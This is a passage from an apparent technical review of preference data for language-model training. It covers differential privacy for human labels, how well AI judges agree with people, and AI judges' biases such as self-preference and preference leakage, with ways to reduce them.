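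Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. Their reward model gave the human-preferred answer the higher score 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Private DPO scored about 52%, and a version of RLHF with noise in both stages scored about 53%. The comparison favours the reward model, however, because the other two are language models, which Cho and Sun scored by the total probability they gave to each answer. That measure penalises long answers and omits the division by the reference model's probability that gives DPO its implied reward. Cho and Sun also report no result without privacy, so it isn't clear how much the noise reduced accuracy. Since accuracy barely changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, the frozen features were probably a bigger limitation than the noise.

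Their simulations give better evidence for separating the two stages, because the true rewards are known. With 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for drifting from the reference model, private DPO left the model almost five times as far from the best possible result as it had been before training. The private reward model closed more than half of that initial distance. With a weaker penalty, the two methods performed about equally well at that sample size.

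### How many labels privacy costs

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that if each human label is flipped with probability q before the developer sees it, n labels carry about as much information as (1 − 2q)² × n unflipped ones.

| ε | Labels that flip | Value of 10,000 flipped labels | Most an adversary can learn about one label, from even odds |
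|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 25 true labels | 52.5% certainty |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 600 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2,140 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 5,800 | 88.1% |

They also prove that, for strict privacy budgets, no other way of randomising labels at the source can do fundamentally better. PrivDPO lost so little at ε = 1 partly because Anthropic-HH is large. With the noise added, its 161,000 comparisons still carry about as much information as 34,000 noise-free ones.

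A large dataset can still contain very few comparisons on a sensitive subject. If 50 of them concern disclosing HIV, adding noise at ε = 1 leaves them with about as much information as 11 comparisons without noise. The model may learn accurately which answers people generally prefer but learn almost nothing about what they think partners owe each other. With so few usable labels, a developer might do better to use them to correct an AI judge than to train on them alone.

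Wu and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.2-1B with 38,821 comparisons. At ε = 0.1, the noisy labels were about as informative as 97 noise-free ones, and the win rate was 53.0%, slightly below the 53.8% from SFT alone. At ε = 2, the win rate rose to 60.7%, well short of the 70.4% from ordinary DPO. The labels at that setting were about as informative as 22,500 noise-free ones, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in training method. Wu and colleagues used PPO, and their theory calls for deliberately cautious reward estimates.

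Privacy adds much less error if people trust the developer with their true labels. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* proves that, when labels are randomly flipped before the developer receives them, collecting four times as many halves the error that privacy adds to the estimated rewards. When the developer holds the true labels and adds noise to the result, four times as many labels cut that added error to a quarter. PrivDPO doesn't get this benefit because it adds separate noise for every comparison, even though the developer has the true labels.

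Cho and Sun reach a similar conclusion for full-record privacy. They prove that the shortfall in the final model's performance is at most roughly proportional to

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

where d is the number of weights in the reward model and n is the number of comparisons. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the price of privacy. The two are equal when n = 1/ε², which is 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1. Beyond that point, the privacy term shrinks faster than the ordinary error. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, and they assume that a linear reward model can represent people's preferences perfectly. The accuracy of about 59% on real comparisons suggests that this assumption is a poor fit.

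A developer could also combine noisy human labels with the synthetic prompts that Yu and colleagues generated under differential privacy. Those prompts would satisfy PrivDPO's assumption that prompts are public. PrivDPO would protect the labelers, whom the generator's guarantee doesn't cover. The two privacy budgets would add up only for someone who had both written one of the original prompts and compared answers.

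## How closely do AI labels match human ones?

If an AI judge chose the same answers as people, a developer could skip both the human labels and the noise that protects them, and lose nothing. The strongest evidence for this substitution comes from a 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues at Google.

They had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, label comparisons that people had already labelled. They fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS by reinforcement learning. Human evaluators ranked answers from the two trained models and the SFT model both had started from. For harmlessness, the evaluators rated each answer separately.

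| Human verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons with the model trained on human labels, evaluators chose the AI-trained model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Both models wrote longer summaries than the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which evaluators tend to prefer. Adjusting for length lowered both models' summary win rates against the SFT model by 12 points, so the two remained about equal.

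But two models can be equally popular without having learned the same preferences. If one gave better answers to personal dilemmas and the other gave better practical instructions, evaluators could prefer each model 50% of the time overall. On held-out comparisons, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels: 74% against 79% for summaries, 68% against 76% for helpfulness, and 70% against 72% for harmlessness. An AI judge also helped pick which version of each model the evaluators saw, which may have made the two models more alike.

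Lee and colleagues think trained human experts should remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

### Newer judges

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with current models, and Lambert knows of no study that finds the best balance of human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks. Recent research mostly measures how often an AI judge's label matches a person's, without training a model on the labels.

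In 2023, PaLM 2 L chose the human-preferred answer 78% of the time for summaries, 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. An earlier estimate put agreement between people on the summaries at 73% to 77%, so the model appeared to match human preferences about as well as another person would. That comparison slightly favors the model, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries where the human annotator had been confident.

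*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. On average, the judges agreed with the datasets' labels 66.5% of the time. This average is an imperfect measure of agreement with people, because some of the labels came from AI models or benchmark answers and some of the judges were very small. Size made a difference, with Qwen3.5-4B scoring 63.8% and Qwen3.5-27B scoring 70.8%.

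*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compared GPT-5-nano's judgments with those of three human annotators on answers to 60 engineering questions and 60 cooking questions. GPT-5-nano agreed with individual annotators 62% to 78% of the time on engineering and 62% to 80% on cooking. The annotators agreed with each other an average of 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. On everyday questions, an AI judge can therefore agree with human annotators nearly as often as they agree with each other.

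### Agreement by subject

An average agreement rate can hide large differences between types of question. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo label pairs of answers and compared its labels with those of human evaluators on 500 pairs in each main category, leaving out ties. The labels matched 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on maths and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where they were no better than guessing.

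The judge tended to reward detailed, attractively written answers even when they were wrong. After training on the judge's labels, a chatbot won more comparisons judged by human evaluators, but the share of its answers that they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. Giving the judge the correct answers to check against raised its agreement to 80% on maths and 82% on multiple choice. Current models are far better at maths, so those gaps have probably narrowed. The same fix isn't possible for questions about values, because they have no answer key.

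Medicine is the most studied of the sensitive subjects. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies that measured agreement between AI judges and experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. GPT-4o did worse on mental and behavioural health than on judging the quality of medical images.

Agreement is high when the judge checks for something definite. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators applied the same checklists to another model's answers and agreed on 95% of 3,864 items. Judging a clinical answer as a whole is harder. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested leading models on five tasks, and none matched the agreement between physicians on all five. GPT-5 gave the highest scores of three commercial judges on one set of cases, but on another it scored answers 15 points lower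 than physicians did.

The gaps are widest when doctors themselves disagree about what matters. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared decisions by 12 models and 25 physicians on the same 50 cases. Depending on the pair, a model and a physician made the same decision in 28% to 76% of cases. Two physicians agreed in 38% to 82%, and two models in 60% to 92%. The models were making decisions rather than comparing answers, but an AI judge with the same priorities would probably apply them when labeling answers.

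There is much less evidence on politics. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people compare arguments about a ban on single-use plastics, and GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the human majority 72% of the time. This result covers one judge and one policy, and it doesn't measure how well the judge matches people outside the majority. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two AI judges agreed on the stance of 93.9% of answers, and of 88.6% of those on climate change. The judges classified positions rather than choosing between them, and the figures compare them only with each other.

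No agreement rates appear to have been published for religion or for personal advice, such as whether to tell a new partner about HIV. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) notes that researchers have studied even patients' own medical questions less than general chat. In a 2023 study of general chat, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. The case for substitution is therefore weakest on the subjects where people have most reason to keep their choices private.

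### How two judges with the same score can teach different values

Suppose 160 people ask about disclosing HIV and compare the same two answers. Of these, 120 prefer answer B, which urges disclosure. The other 40, including the man in the earlier example, prefer answer A, which leaves the decision to them. Two AI judges label all 160 comparisons, and each matches the person's choice 120 times, so both have an agreement rate of 75%.

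Of 160 people, 120 prefer B and 40 prefer A. One judge errs at random and gets a quarter of each group wrong, so it labels 90 + 10 = 100 comparisons in favour of B and 60 in favour of A. The other judge labels every comparison in favour of B, so it is right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second.

If the prompts all look alike, Bradley–Terry training fits a single reward gap between the answers:

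gap in favour of B = ln(labels for B / labels for A)

The people's own labels give a best gap of ln(120/40) = 1.10. The random judge's labels give ln(100/60) = 0.51, so the model learns a preference in the right direction but a weaker one. The one-sided judge's labels have no finite best gap, because a larger gap always fits them better. The gap keeps growing until training stops, which makes people appear to agree on a question that divided them 3 to 1.

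The one-sided judge does more damage if the 40 people's prompts can be distinguished from the rest. Suppose each one mentions a violent former partner. The reward model can then learn a separate gap for such prompts. The random judge labels 30 of these 40 comparisons correctly, which gives a gap of ln(30/10) = 1.10 in favour of A.

| Source of the labels | Gap if all prompts look alike | Gap on the 40 people's prompts if they are recognisable |
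|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 1.10 for B | For A, as large as training allows |
| Random judge | 0.51 for B | 1.10 for A |
| One-sided judge | For B, as large as training allows | For B, as large as training allows |

A developer who knows how often the random judge errs can correct for it, just as they can for labels that a phone flips for privacy. To correct for the one-sided judge, the developer would need to know which people it is wrong about, not only that it is wrong 25% of the time.

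An AI judge receives the prompt and the two answers but no information about the person choosing between them. If people split 3 to 1 over the same text, a judge that always gives the same label can match at most 75% of their choices, and it gets the minority's preference wrong every time. Soft labels would avoid this if the judge gave the majority's answer a probability of 75%, but that probability reflects the model's own uncertainty, which may not match the split among people. The models in the clinical study were rarely uncertain. When asked about the same case ten times, they nearly always made the same decision.

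### What kind of errors do AI judges make?

Cao and colleagues provide good evidence that much of the disagreement is systematic. They asked each judge which answer was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, empathy or detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the questions about individual qualities. The judges chose different winners partly because they weighted those qualities differently. For instance, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

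Each judge's weights were similar when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data, which wouldn't happen if its choices were mostly random. Fitting new weights to the reference labels, without changing the judges' assessments of individual qualities, raised average agreement from 66.5% to 72.0%. So a developer that chooses an AI judge is also choosing which qualities count most. A judge that gives more weight to empathy might well prefer a different answer about HIV from one that gives more weight to firm instructions.

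Written principles don't reliably override these leanings. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model labelled comparisons under Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user). A reward model trained on those labels still rewarded sycophancy. If the man said he would rather not tell his partner, a judge with this bias might choose answer A because it agreed with him, and would choose B for someone who preferred to tell their partner.

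Using several AI judges helps less than expected, because they can share the same errors. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges predicted human preferences less well than one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human labels. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. By contrast, the AI judges in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) were mostly stricter than clinicians, and agreed with them least on safety and helpfulness.

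Errors can also fall more heavily on one group. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that models wrote on proposed US regulations with comments from real organisations. Where both addressed the same point, the models agreed with labour groups 44% of the time and with other groups 54%. Differences in how the groups framed their points explained about half the gap. The models were writing comments rather than labelling comparisons, but a judge with a similar leaning would resemble the one-sided judge in the example.

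Reward models are fairly robust to random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of its training labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. The same number of errors can do much more harm if they follow a pattern. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The smaller of two reward models changed its preference on 23% of pairs when the reversed pairs were those with the clearest difference between answers, and on 40% when they were those with the least clear difference. The difference is likely to be unclear in pairs about contested values.

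Even a slight bias adds up if it always favours the same type of answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a shift in the chance of choosing an answer from 50% to 53%. Under Bradley–Terry, this creates a reward gap of ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. The gap is negligible for one pair, but across thousands of similar prompts the reward model learns to favour that type of answer, and reinforcement learning then makes such answers more common.

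Adding AI labels to human ones can make a model worse. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on image generators in *DeDPO*, using an AI judge that agreed with people about 80% of the time. For one generator, adding 3,750 AI-labelled pairs to 1,250 human-labelled ones lowered an automatic score of human preference from 27.76 to 27.39. For a larger generator, the same mixture raised the score from 28.34 to 28.71. Researchers couldn't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the AI labels would help, but they can correct for bias in those labels if they have some human ones.

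### Position and length

Position bias is easy to detect, and averaging over both answer orders cancels much of it. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times in 56% of cases.

Length bias is harder to deal with because reversing the order of the answers doesn't change their length, and a longer answer is sometimes better. Cao and colleagues found that longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in a superficial feature such as length. Models trained to predict preferences disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of those tests. In the HIV example, a judge with a length bias might choose answer A because an extra sentence about disclosure laws makes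 it longer, regardless of the quality of the advice.

### Do human labels express real preferences?

Defenders of AI labels can reply that human labels are a poor standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often rate answers they have no opinion about, or make up an opinion on the spot. In one dataset, an annotator rated a chatbot's routine greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, an annotator gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 and a reworded version 0.

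In the first dataset, the same person's scores for two nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In the second dataset, which concerns harm, inconsistent annotators gave lower ratings. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

These results concern scores out of 100, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier. They also haven't shown that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better model. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may be arithmetic, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

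In Wu's experiment, 50 people each compared pairs of chatbot answers. On some trials, the next page secretly swapped the answers and asked people why they had chosen the one they had actually rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many defended the wrong answer. Nine of 15 AI judges almost always objected when told they had made the opposite choice, but most of the judges gave up their actual choice under mild social pressure. Ordinary labelling doesn't involve swapped choices or social pressure, so these experiments show how weakly people and models hold their choices but don't measure how many labels are wrong.

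Unstable human labels make a judge's agreement rate look better. Suppose one of two answers is better and each person chooses it 85% of the time. Two people would agree only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, while a perfect judge would match a person's choice 85% of the time. A judge that matches a person's choice 75% of the time is about as reliable as one person, which may be good enough for a question about cooking.

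This defence is much weaker for questions about values. If people have no real preference and choose at random, their labels divide evenly and the reward gap stays near zero. A consistent AI judge labels all those comparisons the same way, creating a strong preference where people had none. Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that human errors don't always cancel out either, but that is a reason to collect better human labels, not evidence that the judge's choice is anyone's preference. They extend their criticism to AI judges, since developers check them against the same human ratings.

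People are also surer about some things than others. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed 33% to 50% of the swaps in choices about their own moral or political attitudes, compared with 9% for chatbot answers. A man deciding whether to disclose his HIV status has probably given it more thought than a paid annotator gives a greeting.

Finding out which preferences are stable reduces people's privacy. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the same person equivalent questions at different times, which requires the developer to link that person's answers. Each extra label also uses more of the person's privacy budget.

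### What the leading laboratories do

According to Lambert, academic studies generally find that synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data, but leading AI companies still value human data highly and pay heavily for it. A contract of about $500,000 counts as small, and companies probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never go into a finished model.

That shows what these companies believe, but they could be wrong. Human data may give them finer control over how a model behaves in a real product, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied this. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback later.

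In some research that Lambert cites, the best results come from sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to AI. A developer would then have fewer human labels to protect. But the difficult comparisons would include contested questions like the one about HIV, where a person's choice reveals the most.

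## Do AI judges favour answers like their own?

A judge's label can depend on which model wrote the answers as well as on what they say. Suppose that, in the HIV example, different models write answers A and B, and B urges disclosure. If the model that wrote B is also the judge, it may choose B because B resembles its own usual writing. The label will then look like a judgement about disclosure.

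Self-preference bias is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answers, minus the share in which an independent standard of quality would pick them. If a judge picks its own answers over a rival's 60% of the time, and careful human raters would pick them 52% of the time, the bias is 8 percentage points. The 60% alone does not show bias, because a model that writes better answers should pick them more often. If the raters had picked its answers 65% of the time, the judge would have undervalued its own work by 5 points.

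Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the same idea in Bradley–Terry terms:

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is the real gap in quality and b is the bonus the judge gives its own answers. If the gap is the same on every prompt, the example gives δ = ln(52/48) = 0.08 and δ + b = ln(60/40) = 0.41, so the bonus is about four times the real gap. The same bonus adds fewer percentage points when one model is much better than the other. For example, a judge whose answers deserve to win 90% of the time would pick them 92.6% of the time. Biases in percentage points are therefore comparable only when the models are about equally good.

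### Separating bias from quality

Chen and colleagues took their standard from three models unrelated to the judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. By that standard, Qwen2.5-72B slightly undervalued its own answers to general instructions when comparing them with Llama-3.1-70B's. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, but under the standard they won 54.5% of the time. Llama picked Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, so comparing the two judges without the standard would have made Qwen appear to favour itself.

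Small judges looked much more biased. The bias was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. The standard is also imperfect. On 100 pairs that people also compared, one model's win rate was 66% under the standard and 63% under the human judgments, so a bias of two or three points is too small to trust.

Most of the 41.7 points probably isn't favouritism. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones picks its own about half the time, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, it shows a "bias" of 42 points without favouring them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) had already suggested this. On tasks with checkable answers, when strong models preferred their own answers, it was mostly because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly on questions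 the judge had answered badly.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer on questions where that answer was worse than a reference answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference, and measured again. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second. On Chen and colleagues' data, the smallest Qwen model had a 49.8% probability of voting for its own losing answers, and almost exactly the same probability of voting for other models' losing answers. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

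The self-preference that remained after the control was larger in bigger models. On general instructions, Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters or fewer showed none, while the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions showed 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. Chen and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that larger judges are less biased. The findings differ partly because Chen and colleagues' measure lets errors cancel, so a judge that wrongly picks its own answer ten times and wrongly rejects it ten times has a bias of zero. Roytburg and colleagues look only at the answers that deserved to lose.

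The control removed nearly all the bias on hard maths problems but only about 68% on questions about truthfulness. Favouritism may therefore matter more where no answer key exists, although a clear bias also remained on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If some of the substitute answers came from models closely related to the judge, the control would have removed any preference for those models along with the noise.

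### Large biases in both directions

Another approach compares only answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give scores out of 10 to 20 models' answers to 100 general instructions. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. They counted how often the judge picked its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs in which neither answer was the judge's.

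Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

These figures probably reflect other preferences as well as self-preference. The baseline counts each pair twice, with each answer in turn as the target, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This adjusts for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for the judge's other preferences. A judge that prefers detailed answers will appear to favour itself if it writes them, and to favour its rivals if it writes briefly. "Equal quality" is also approximate, because the two scoring models differed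 by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap that the researchers treat as no difference. However, human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs on 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 one-sentence options. The models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen each one.

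Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 1.09 points more than other models' sets, but nearly every judge ranked Kimi's sets among the best. Qwen3.6-35B gave its own sets 0.90 points less. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score. This suggests that much of the bias in other studies is a response to style. Real answers do differ in style, so judges may still favour their own when comparing them.

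### Favouring relatives

A judge may also favour models from its own family, meaning models built in a similar way by the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge compared its own answers, so any favouritism was towards other models in its family.

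Awuni and colleagues found that all four AI judges favoured answers from their own model family. They compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with the other three judges' support for the same answers. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so both judges had a bias of 7.6 points. Gemma had the largest bias, 8.4 points, and Llama the smallest, 3.4. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers mostly measures quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. That comparison gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none.

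Two people also compared some of the answers without knowing who wrote them. Adding their verdicts to the statistical model as a measure of quality left the family effect almost unchanged. The true effect may be larger than these figures, because the AI judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties, which removes any favouritism in them.

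### Recognition, familiarity and shared training

One proposed cause is that judges recognise their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported in 2024 that the better a model could identify its own summaries, the more it favoured them. The researchers also trained models to recognise their own writing almost perfectly, to test whether recognition drives the preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their control on the same kinds of news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own losing summary than for another model's. Those results cover only 59 summaries from one dataset and 104 from another, but they make recognition a doubtful explanation for the original finding.

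Telling an AI judge which answer is its own can create a bias that wasn't there before. Chae and colleagues labelled each set of story ingredients as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the effect was the same whether the label was true or false. In a smaller test on research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered those for feasibility.

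Familiarity has stronger support as an explanation for real text. A language model gives a probability to every word or word fragment, and text with high probabilities on average has low perplexity. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. A typical fragment from a related model had a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for one from an unrelated model. When they controlled for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, because better writing may also be easier to predict.

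Chae and colleagues take their results as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model's choices followed a recognisable pattern but the judges didn't favour them. This is weak evidence about ordinary answers, since the judges all read the same human-written sentences and the wording was no more familiar to one judge than to another.

Shared training data can make text familiar to a judge. Chen and colleagues tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's bias fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. The two models may simply have started writing alike, leaving a judge less difference to reward. The drop doesn't prove that the judges are neutral. If the judge, the candidates and the standard used to measure bias all reflect the same taste, the measured bias can be zero while training still rewards that taste.

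### When both answers come from the model in training

In many training runs, the model being trained writes both candidate answers. *Constitutional AI* labelled its harmlessness comparisons this way. A judge's preference for its own answers over another model's then can't affect the label, because both answers have the same author. A preference for familiar style still can, because one of the two answers will usually be closer to the way the judge writes. In Awuni and colleagues' data, an advantage of one standard deviation in predictability went with an increase of 0.144 in the log-odds of winning. If the link is causal, the more familiar of two equally good answers would win 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. A small, consistent bias like this adds up over thousands of comparisons, and the model could start to write more like its judge.

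An AI judge can change how a small model writes with very few labels. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote all the candidate answers, and an AI judge chose between answers of similar length. The researchers kept only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. After four and a half minutes of DPO on 89 pairs, the tuned model won 18 blind comparisons on held-out prompts, lost two and tied four. Repetition, the fault the judges cited most often, disappeared from its answers, and its writing scored much higher for sounding like speech. Most people would welcome those changes, but the same process would also pass on any of the judge's preferences that people don't share.

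### When several models write the answers

Self-preference directly affects the labels when a judge compares its own answers with those of other models. Over 1,000 prompts, the judge that picks its own answers 60% of the time where the standard supports 52% labels 600 comparisons in its own favour instead of 520. Bradley–Terry training then learns a reward gap of 0.41 instead of 0.08. The reward model has no record of which model wrote each answer, so it attaches the extra reward to whatever the judge's answers have in common, which could be their headings, their friendly openings or a habit of urging disclosure.

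The AI-labelled dataset UltraFeedback contains answers from several models. A developer can avoid the direct form of the bias by choosing a judge from a model family that produced none of the answers being compared.

AI judges may be more biased against human writing than against other models' writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common, and had several models write their own versions. When judging, the larger models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones. After controlling for quality, the researchers measured a bias above 65% for those models, and above 80% for GPT-4o. The results against other models' versions were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own to Llama's, while GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference.

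Preference data could have the same problem as résumés if a developer paid doctors to write some of the candidate answers. An AI judge might reject a doctor's answer because it is written in a doctor's style, and the professional judgement in it would be lost.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also give inflated scores to a model trained on its answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this effect its name. The term refers to the judge's preferences passing into the other model through synthetic training data, not to a leak of personal information.

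The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the models that had taught them as judges. If GPT-4o prefers its own student 60% of the time and Gemini prefers that student 40% of the time, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess for the two judges.

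For Mistral-7B students trained on answers from either GPT-4o or Gemini, the score was 23.6%. Two judges would produce roughly that score if each gave its own student 62% and the other's student 38%. The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
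| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges and doesn't show which of them is right. It was close to zero for the pair of students trained on GPT-4o and Llama, and all the large scores involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, so each could favour the other's student as much as its own. Comparisons with human labels give firmer evidence. GPT-4 wrongly preferred models trained on its own family's answers more often than it wrongly rejected them, with a gap of 17.8 points between the two error rates.

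The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, so they don't seem to need to recognise an answer to favour it. A small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified which one had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers had clearly acquired distinctive patterns. Leakage was weakest on maths questions. It was stronger on writing questions and when the judge's reasons concerned subjective qualities such as fairness.

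In a variation on the experiment, the student first learned from human-written answers, and the related model then supplied only the labels for DPO. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. AI labels therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's style than AI-written answers do, which is the most useful result for a developer choosing between AI labels and fully synthetic data. Li and colleagues tested this with one kind of student and one pair of judges, and a small effect on style doesn't guarantee a small effect on values.

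Leakage also makes win rates less trustworthy. In the main runs of *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), GPT-4o both generated the training data and judged the results, and the researchers cite the score of about 24% as a reason for caution. Yu and colleagues' comparison of real and private synthetic prompts is safer. GPT-4 judged answers from a related model, but that model answered both sets of prompts, so any favouritism should apply to both.

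### What reduces the bias

The easiest precaution is not to tell the judge who wrote each answer. This prevents the effect that Chae and colleagues produced with their notes, but it leaves the style of the answers unchanged.

Rewriting both answers in the same style can reduce a judge's bias toward answers like its own. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 do this, the bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Li and colleagues removed distinctive style from their student models' answers, and one leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Changing only the wording had less effect, and in their test against human labels, paraphrasing didn't help. A developer could show the judge the rewritten answers and train on the originals, as long as the rewriting didn't change the advice.

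Asking the judge to reason before it chooses has given inconsistent results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, reasoning helped some judges but increased the bias of Qwen models. Yang and colleagues had more success when they had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased judges. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the bias of the other three must have fallen by less than 20% on average.

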